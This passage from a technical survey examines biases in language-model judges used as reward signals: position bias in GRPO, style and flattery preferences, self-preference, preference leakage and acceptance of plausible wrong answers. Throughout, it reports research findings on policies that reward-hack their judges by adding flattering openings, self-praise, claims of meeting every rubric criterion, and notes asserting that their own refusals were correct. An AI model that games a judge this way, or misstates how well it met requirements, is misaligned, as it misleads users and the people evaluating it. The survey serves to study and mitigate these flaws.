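Comparing every pair in a group of $G$ answers takes $G(G-1)/2$ judge calls, which is 28 for eight answers and 120 for sixteen. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) reduces this by letting only the winners of each round go on to the next. A knockout among eight answers takes seven comparisons, so three tournaments take 21 calls. This cut training time from 88.6 to 67.8 hours, and the trained policy scored 6 points higher than one trained with all pairs compared. The reduction grows with the group, since three tournaments among sixteen answers would take 45 calls instead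 of 120. However, a verdict decided by an answer's place in the prompt can eliminate a good answer in the first round, which is one reason to run several tournaments.

Asking the judge to rank the whole group in a single call would take even less compute. But of the list methods tested in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), asking directly for a ranked list produced the most position bias, and working out pairwise preferences first produced the least.

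### What a slot advantage does to the reward

The numbers below, calculated from the logistic model rather than measured in an experiment, illustrate how much harm a position bias does. They assume $b = 2$, a strong bias under which the first of two equal answers wins 88% of the time. Claude-v1's bias in 2023 was roughly this strong. Each number is how often an answer beats another that is worse by $q$.

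| Quality gap $q$ | No bias | $b = 2$, random order | $b = 2$, always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 55% | 92% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 98% |

If the order is random, the better answer comes first half the time, so its chance of winning is the average of $\sigma(q+2)$ and $\sigma(q-2)$. Neither answer gains from its position on average, but quality counts for less. When the quality gap $q$ is very small, the expected difference in reward between the two answers is about 42% of what it would be without bias ($\sigma'(2)/\sigma'(0) = 0.105/0.25$). At a gap of 2, it is 63%.

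GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but this doesn't undo the shrinkage because it scales up the noise as well. With nearly equal answers in random order, each verdict is still about as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the noise is as large as it would be without the bias, while the signal is only 42% as strong. Recovering the same precision would take $1/0.42^2$, or about 5.7, times as many comparisons. With a weaker bias of $b = 0.5$, 94% of the reward difference remains.

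A fixed order within the group would be worse than a random one. If the judge always saw the answers in the order the policy wrote them, the first of eight answers would be in the first slot for all seven of its comparisons, and the last answer would never be in that slot. With equal quality and $b = 2$, their expected rewards would be 0.88 and 0.12. Training would reinforce whatever the first answer happened to contain. Over many groups the effect should average out like other noise, but it would make each update less reliable.

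The right-hand column applies when the policy's answer always goes first against a fixed baseline. A policy exactly as good as the baseline would then win 88% of comparisons, and a reader who expects equal policies to win 50% would think it far better. The bias inflates the win rate from the start of training, though, so it doesn't explain a later rise. It also makes real progress look smaller, since an improvement from $q = 0$ to $q = 1$ raises the win rate by only 7 points, compared with 23 points for an unbiased judge. Switching the answer's position between two measurements could produce a large rise or fall on its own. *GOPO* (2026) avoids this fixed advantage by randomising the order whenever GPT-5 compares the answers of two trained policies.

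The policy cannot move its answer to the favoured slot through anything it writes, so training has no behaviour to reinforce. Position bias should therefore mainly weaken the training signal or distort a reported win rate. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists position bias among the judge biases that a trained model may learn to exploit, but this is a general warning, and there appears to be no published case of a policy doing so. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained with pairwise reasoning judges learned to manipulate the comparison through the text of their answers, not their position.

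### Asking in both orders

The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and a tie otherwise. If a tie counts as half a win for each answer, position no longer decides the reward. But the policy learns nothing from small improvements that the judge could detect in only one order. Averaging the judge's probabilities from the two orders keeps more of that information and still gives two equal answers 50% each.

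Swapping doubles the number of calls, from 28 to 56 for a group of eight answers. If a developer can make two calls per pair, swapping the order is better than randomising it for each call. In the illustration with $b = 2$ and equal answers, the average of two swapped verdicts has a variance of 0.053, compared with 0.125 for two verdicts in independently random orders, assuming that the judge's two verdicts are otherwise independent. With only one call per pair, random order at least prevents a systematic advantage, and Zheng and colleagues suggest it for large samples.

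Removing the position bias doesn't necessarily make a judge much more accurate. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged each decision model's probabilities over both orders of the answers, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. Confident verdicts rarely flipped when the order was reversed, so a developer could save money by running the second order only when the first verdict is close, although most verdicts in a GRPO group may be close.

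Some developers try to make the judge more consistent. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three worked examples to the prompt, which made each call four times as expensive. They kept the plain prompt because a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate and the examples might introduce new biases. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that trains the judge by rewarding it for correct verdicts and for giving the same verdict whichever answer comes first. The reward for correctness is essential because a judge could earn the other reward by always choosing the longer answer.

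## Judges swayed by format, tone and self-praise

Judges respond to an answer's formatting, tone and wording, all of which the policy controls, unlike the answer's position in the judge's prompt. Researchers have studied the effects of lists, headings, bold type, cheerful or confident language, flattery of the user, and citations and technical terms that lend an answer authority. Some judges favour particular words, or answers that contain self-praise, such as a closing statement that the answer meets every requirement.

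None of these features is always a flaw. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a real citation lets the reader check a claim. To measure bias toward a feature, a test therefore has to change only that feature.

### Changing one feature at a time

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built a set of such tests, called CALM, for 12 biases. A judge first compares two answers, $R_1$ and $R_2$, to a question $Q$ under instructions $I$. Another language model then rewrites one answer, with orders to change one feature and keep the meaning, and the judge compares the pair again:

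$$y = J(I, Q, R_1, R_2), \qquad \hat y = J(I, Q, R_1, g(R_2))$$

Here $g$ is the rewriting step. In the test for authority bias, for instance, GPT-4 adds an invented book reference to an answer. One example answer claims that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 and cites a nonexistent textbook on comparing decimals.

The robustness rate is the share of pairs for which $y = \hat y$. Since a judge may also change its verdict at random, Ye and colleagues had it judge the original pair a second time and called the share of unchanged verdicts the consistency rate. Subtracting the robustness rate from the consistency rate gives a rough estimate of how many verdicts changed because of the feature:

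| Judge | Fake citation (percentage points) | Emotional wording (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 30 |
| Qwen2-72B | 13 | 34 |
| GLM-4 | 9 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 | 5 | 34 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 34 |

The citation column is less precise than the consistency rate, because the citation test used 150 pairs and the consistency rate comes from 439, but comparing them is still useful. GPT-4 Turbo changed 15% of its verdicts after the fake citation was added and 14% when nothing was different, so little of the 15% can be attributed to the citation. Invented books and quotations had more effect than invented web addresses. In some cases the judges gave the fake citation as a reason for their choice.

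The robustness rate doesn't show which way verdicts moved. Ye and colleagues checked this separately for emotional wording and found that the judges mostly favoured answers without it. Fearful language hurt an answer's chances most and cheerful language least. Some of this preference may be justified. In their example of a frustrated tone, a sum "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality", which most people would call a worse answer to an arithmetic question. Changing an answer's tone can easily change its quality too, so the third of verdicts that changed were not necessarily all wrong.

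Judges can also detect a feature and still be swayed by it. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to look for bias in the judging material, it identified emotional wording in 96% of cases, yet the same kind of wording had changed about a third of its verdicts.

Some of the 12 biases matter less in training because they are triggered by changes to the judge's instructions, which the policy doesn't write. For example, one test adds the claim that 90% of people believe a certain answer is better, and another adds an author's identity.

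### Comparing judges with people

CALM includes no human judgments of the rewritten answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected them for five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Because a rewriting model leaves its own habits in the text, they had a model add the feature to each answer, then remove it from the result, and compared the two rewritten versions.

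The flattering version of an answer about exercise congratulates the user on an insightful question. The version with jargon uses "hemodynamic homeostasis" for healthy blood pressure. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The researchers then ran four reward models and three chat models on the same pairs. They report how often a model chose the version with the feature and how often its choice differed from the human majority.

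The chat models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. With 100 pairs, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The chat models also favoured vague answers much more than people did.

Lists look less worrying because most people also prefer them. Models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Averaged over all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

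The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with people on roughly 40% of the pairs because they accepted flattery on different ones. A developer who checked only the overall rate would have missed this disagreement.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the bias to the data used to train the reward models. In a sample of 2,500 human choices, people picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. They picked the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. These preferences are modest and, in ordinary data, may reflect real quality, since a careful answer is more likely to have some structure. The reward models seem to have exaggerated them. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

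The researchers then added training pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models' scores on a standard test of reward models barely changed. Disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.8 points, but disagreement over lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and over flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models hadn't been choosing lists or flattery more often than people did, so the extra training pushed them too far toward rejecting both.

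### Style against correctness

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined how much style counts with a judge that is also supposed to consider correctness. It used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions. The benchmark's judge writes its own answer to each question, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, once in each order.

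Feuer and colleagues prompted the judge to give a verdict on each of five criteria as well as an overall one. Across the models they tested and four judges, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness.

The 0.999 correlation between the judge's style and overall verdicts may overstate the influence of style, because the judge gave both verdicts in response to the same prompt. "Style" is vague, so a judge that favored an answer for any reason may have raised its style score to match. The correlation with correctness is also high, because better models tend to be better at several things at once.

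Their second experiment is more informative, because they altered the answers directly. They took one model's answers, made a single kind of change to all of them, and ran the benchmark again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with plain vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
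| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The researchers altered the facts by hand, for example by changing a claim that something always holds to one that it never does. A language model made the other changes and was told to leave the facts alone. The changes differ in size, since the sarcasm runs through the whole answer and the error affects one fact. A person might also prefer a polite answer with one mistake to an obnoxious one without any. But if the reward barely falls when an important fact is wrong, training will do little to correct the error, while a small change in tone could raise the reward a lot.

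The altered answers came from a model with only 8 billion parameters. Models of this kind had been ranking above GPT-4 on the benchmark, which Feuer and colleagues attribute to long, didactic and blandly polite answers. They call this "stylistic reward hacking". All these judges are from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

### Style control

Style control is a statistical correction for some of these effects. It comes from Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers. The usual ranking gives each model $m$ a strength $\beta_m$ and chooses the strengths that best predict the votes. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the difference in style between the two answers as a further predictor:

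$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)$$

As before, $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The list $z$ holds four differences between the answers: their length in tokens, and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The list $\gamma$ holds the weight of each difference, which the regression estimates from the votes. For length, the entry in $z$ is

$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{T_A - T_B}{T_A + T_B}$$

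where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the token counts. Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra tokens count for a lot between short answers (40 against 20 gives 0.33) and for very little between long ones (520 against 500 gives 0.02).

The corrected ranking uses only the strengths $\beta$. Suppose two models have equal strengths, but one formats its answers so that $\gamma \cdot z$ equals 0.4. That model will win about 60% of votes, but the corrected ranking will put the two level. The method resembles the length correction in AlpacaEval, except that AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, while this method uses the same weights for all.

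In the data at the time, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest weight. Arena-Hard-Auto's developers later applied the same regression to its verdicts, which come from a language-model judge. In that version, $\gamma$ measures the judge's response to style instead of the public's.

Style control can remove only the average advantage of the features in $z$. The four original features didn't include tone. When Arena's *Sentiment Control* added the number of emoji and a five-step rating of tone, made by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the ranking changed again. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones in 64% of votes. CALM's judges, by contrast, tended to mark emotional language down, though mostly on mathematics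 and science questions, where people might do the same. Controlling for flattery and self-praise would require adding further terms to $z$.

The regression also shares a weakness of the AlpacaEval correction, since it can't separate a feature's own appeal from that of better content that comes with it. Say that one unit of extra style is worth $\gamma$, and that it tends to come with $\rho$ units of extra quality that the regression has no measure of. The estimated weight will then be roughly

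$$\hat\gamma \approx \gamma + \rho$$

and the correction will remove the quality along with the style. Li and colleagues say as much about their own method: it is observational, and only an experiment that varied style at random could separate the two.

Using a single weight for each feature is also a compromise. A bulleted list may help in a comparison of laptops but be out of place in a letter of condolence, and the regression gives it the same weight in both.

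Correcting a leaderboard changes a model's rank, but it doesn't affect training unless the developer also puts the correction into the reward. A developer could subtract $\hat\gamma \cdot z$ from the judge's score during training, which would probably discourage excess headings and bold type. The policy could still raise its score through any feature missing from $z$.

### OpenAI's creature words

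A reward can favour a feature so specific that nobody would think to include it in a regression. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. The company was checking the model for verbal habits after users complained that it was too familiar. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked for it to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

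The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions called for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

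The instructions partly explain the habit, but not why it was growing from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement-learning answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

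That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. As training went on, however, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. OpenAI thinks reused data helped to spread them. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained creature words, so the policy wrote more of them. Some of its answers then went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and this made the habit stronger. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 turned out to contain many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

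OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the words.

In this case, a narrow preference in a reward became a habit that users noticed, but the reward may not have come from a language-model judge. OpenAI calls the source a "reward signal" and doesn't say whether it was a prompted judge, a trained reward model or something else. The 76.2% figure also doesn't show that the words themselves raised the score. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the answer, as in CALM, would show whether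 the word itself made a difference. OpenAI doesn't describe such a test or say how large the difference in scores was.

### Opening compliments and self-praise

Developers who use language-model judges have reported policies that flatter the user or praise their own answers. Wang and colleagues list several such reports, including 2025 work on rubric anchors by Huang and colleagues, and also produced self-praise deliberately by rewarding it. Liu and colleagues' policy learned something similar and followed its refusals with a note saying that the refusal was correct.

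Rubrics risk rewarding self-praise. If a criterion requires an answer to consider the costs, a sentence saying that it has done so looks like evidence, and is easier to write than an analysis of the costs. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found policies producing answers with statements that they were correct or complied with the rubric, and a judge that could give such answers high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers searched for typical phrases, then had Qwen3-32B regrade the matching answers, with instructions not to reward a claim on its own. For their main evaluation, they had GPT-4o-mini regrade every answer. That judge had to quote supporting text for each content criterion, and the grading procedure checked the quotes. Regrading every answer is safer than a phrase search, which misses claims worded differently.

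The Chinese company Moonshot AI wrote rules against flattery and self-praise into its judge. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model compares pairs of its own answers using several rubrics. One rubric, meant to eliminate reward hacking, forbids answers from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!", and from explaining why they are good or how they fulfilled the request. A more general rubric also discourages flattery and comments on the conversation itself. For tasks with complicated instructions, Moonshot added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

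Moonshot gives no figures for how much these rules reduced either habit. The judge also has some freedom to weigh most rubrics against its own preferences, so breaking a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee a lower score. While the policy trains, Moonshot keeps training the judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping to improve its verdicts on other tasks.

Moonshot warns that the rules may sometimes lead the model to overstate its certainty. The ban on self-assessment also covers remarks such as "I might be wrong", and another part of the rubric rewards a single, decisive answer. The judge may therefore prefer confident answers even when a question has no clear answer.

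## Judges that favour their own and related models' writing

A judge has a self-preference bias if it rates its own model's answers higher than their quality deserves. Counting how often it prefers them doesn't measure this, because they may be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing the writers' names. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked Opus first, so that figure alone isn't evidence of bias. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answers in only 18.8% of comparisons, yet it ranked them slightly higher than the other judges did.

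### Separating bias from quality

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use people's choices as the standard. They took pairs of chatbot answers in which the judge's own model had written one and people had already picked the better, and defined

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other})$$

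The score is the rate at which a judge agrees with people when they prefer its own answer, minus the rate when they prefer another model's. A judge that agrees equally often in both cases scores zero. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 as judge agreed in 1,852 of them (94.5%). They preferred the other model's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 (42.5%). Its score is therefore 0.520, the highest of the eight models tested. Three of the eight scored slightly below zero.

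The measure has the same form as Saito and colleagues' measure of length bias, and it also treats the human choice as correct. Human errors can therefore raise the score a great deal when one model is much stronger. Suppose the judge's own answer is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and people pick the worse answer 10% of the time at random. They will prefer the judge's answer in 820 pairs, 810 of them correctly, and the other answer in 180 pairs, 90 of them correctly. A perfect judge would agree with them in 810 of the 820 pairs and 90 of the 180. The difference between those two rates gives it a score of 0.49, even though it has no bias. GPT-4 won 88% of its pairs in the real data, so some of its score of 0.520 could come from human error.

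Ansari and colleagues measure this bias without human choices by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Their main measure is the average rank that the seven other judges give an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. The difference was above zero for all eight judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol at 2.94 and Qwen 3.8 27B at 0.32.

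This shows that each judge differs from the others in a consistent direction when rating its own answers, but not that the others are right. A model that considers one treatment best will recommend it and will also give higher ranks to answers that recommend it. That model may be right and the other seven wrong. A review by physicians could help settle this, but Ansari and colleagues had not completed theirs.

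The bias can also depend on whether the judge ranks answers or scores them. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Raw scores partly reflect how strictly each judge grades all answers.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether 20 models favoured their own answers over others of similar quality. Two other judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of ten, and a pair counted as equal if its average scores were within 0.25 points. This matching is approximate, since the two judges' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points. The researchers measured how often each model chose its own answer both times when the pair was shown in each order. They then subtracted a baseline rate, measured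 by how often the model chose a designated answer in pairs written by two other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against 42.2%.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Tasks with checkable answers let researchers distinguish justified self-preference from the harmful kind. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions, and looked at pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer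 mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to favour their own answers more.

A judge might do this without any special liking for its own text. If it couldn't solve the problem, it probably can't recognise the correct solution either. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model, and kept the correct answer the same. Writing $s$ for the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer, their measure is

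$$\Delta s = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers to mathematics problems an average probability of 32.9%, slightly less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Some larger models showed a real preference for their own answers. On a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 62.0%, 19.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

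The policy earns the same undeserved reward whether the judge prefers its own text or can't solve the problem. The cause matters for the remedy, because an unrelated judge of the same ability would remove only the part of that reward that comes from self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. With the extra control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped inconsistently, and that Qwen models often favoured their own answers more when they reasoned first.

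### Recognising text or finding it predictable

One explanation for self-preference is that the model recognises its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with summaries of news articles. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90%. Across the fine-tuned models, preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with the ability to recognise them.

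Fine-tuning might have changed the judges in some other way, so the researchers also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or vowel count of two summaries. These versions fell on the same line. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own name. On the other dataset, and with Llama 2, swapping made no clear difference.

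Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. Both measures are also average probabilities, and fine-tuning made the judges more confident in general, which could have changed both at once.

The other explanation is that a judge favours text it finds predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure is perplexity, which for an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ is

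$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge's model gives each token, given the question and the earlier tokens. If it gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity because it generates them by choosing tokens to which it gives high probability.

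Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with people's. Four of the six open models they tested as judges favoured the more predictable, lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose an answer about equally often whether or not the pair included one of their own, which suggests that authorship itself made little difference.

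This evidence is weaker for GPT-4 than for those small models because GPT-4's perplexities weren't available, though it had the largest bias. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead favour answers that follow its own policies. For example, when asked to list blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. People preferred GPT-3.5's plain list, but GPT-4 as judge preferred the answer with the explanation.

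Ansari and colleagues' results suggest that recognising a name isn't the main cause of this bias in current models. When they labelled each answer with its writer, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. This doesn't rule out self-recognition, because a judge could still recognise its own style in an unlabelled answer. A developer with access to the judge's token probabilities can test the role of predictability more directly by including those probabilities in the statistical analysis, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does for preferences within model families.

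### Judges and their relatives

Choosing a different model as judge may not remove the bias if the two models are related. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were somewhat less likely to mark an answer from their own family as unacceptable, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own or their family's answers even when a program could check every criterion. This bias was about as strong as in ordinary pointwise scoring, but much weaker than in pairwise judging.

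Training data can create a similar relationship between models from different families. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge these student models. Preference leakage is their term for a judge overrating a student because the student learned from the judge's answers or those of a related model.

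If a student wins a share $a$ of comparisons when its own teacher judges and a share $b$ when the other student's teacher judges, its score simplifies to $(a-b)/(a+b)$. The overall score is the average for the two students. For example, if each student won 62% with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other, the overall score would be 24%.

| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
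|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may favour the same style, so the last row doesn't show that they are unbiased. When Li and colleagues replaced part of a student model's training data with answers from people or a mixture of other models, the leakage shrank roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

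Judges may also favour models that make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity as

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies. In a simpler version that only counts whether each answer is correct, two independent models with 80% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. If they actually match on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

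Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from a range of models as right or wrong, without giving the judges the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher it scored, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, because good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A simple explanation is that similar models make the same mistakes, so the judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer itself.

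### When the policy and the judge are related

When a model judges its own answers in GRPO, every answer in the group comes from that model, so a self-preference that added the same amount to each score would cancel out. The bias affects training only if it raises some answers' scores more than others. This would happen if the judge favoured predictable text, because an answer in the model's usual phrasing would then score higher than an equally good answer phrased differently.

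A simple calculation shows where this could lead. Suppose the judge's score for an answer $y$ is its true quality $q(y)$ plus $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the probability $p_J(y)$ that the judge's model would write it. Suppose also that training penalises drift from the starting policy $\pi_0$, with weight $\beta$. The policy that maximises the total is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\; p_J(y)^{\lambda/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

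If the judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy, $p_J$ equals $\pi_0$ and the exponents add up to $1 + \lambda/\beta$. With $\lambda = \beta$, two equally good answers that the policy used to write 60% and 40% of the time would end up at 69% and 31%. The policy would increasingly repeat what it already tended to write. If the judge changes along with the policy, as in *SIGMA*, its preferences could follow the policy's narrowing habits and reinforce them. If the judge is a different model, the middle term pulls the policy towards that model's phrasing. (The formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so it also favours short answers. Perplexity averages over tokens to avoid this.)

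Favouring familiar answers isn't always harmful, because the answer a model gives most often may also be its best. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studies a simpler reward that uses no judge and scores each answer by the share of answers in its group that match it. If five of eight answers are 12 and three are 15, each 12 scores 0.625 and each 15 scores 0.375. Training then makes 12 more likely, which helps if 12 is correct but reinforces the mistake if it isn't. A related judge could have a similar effect when it shares the most common errors of the model being trained.

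The link from predictability to drift is an inference from static tests and this calculation. No published reinforcement-learning run appears to isolate it. Li and colleagues showed that a judge can favour a student model trained on the judge's writing, but they didn't then train the students on the judge's scores. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the judges but didn't test what a policy would learn from them. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding runs, the policy was its own judge, but its answers also grew much longer, so the score gains can't be attributed to self-preference.

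To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same policy, one with a related judge and one with an unrelated judge of similar accuracy. They could then measure the perplexity of both policies' answers under both judges and check quality separately. Falling perplexity in a single run would be weak evidence, because reinforcement learning can make a policy's answers more uniform even when the judge does not prefer familiar text.

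## Judges that accept plausible wrong answers

A reference-free judge can solve the problem itself and compare the results, or it can read the answer and assess whether it looks right. The second method takes less work, but a wrong answer can look right if its steps follow a familiar pattern and the final number is a reasonable size. Judges often seem to rely on whether an answer looks right, even on problems they could solve.

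### Judging without knowing the answer

Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected human verdicts on whether chatbots' answers were correct, including answers to finance questions. Without a reference answer, language-model judges agreed well with the human verdicts only on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves. A judge that can't solve a problem must still give a verdict, and can base it only on how the answer reads.

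A judge without a reference answer can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi summarise a study in which such a judge rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. The study didn't train a policy, but a judge might also miss more of a policy's mistakes as the policy improves during training.

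A judge can grade poorly even with the source documents in its prompt. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 was given the relevant policy text and graded a small model's answers to students' questions about policies. On a scale from 0 to 2, it gave the answers an average of 1.44 for correctness, while people gave them 1.24. Its verdicts on individual answers agreed with theirs only slightly more often than chance. The averages were much closer on whether answers kept to the policy text (1.67 from GPT-5.4 and 1.63 from people), which a judge can check by comparing passages.

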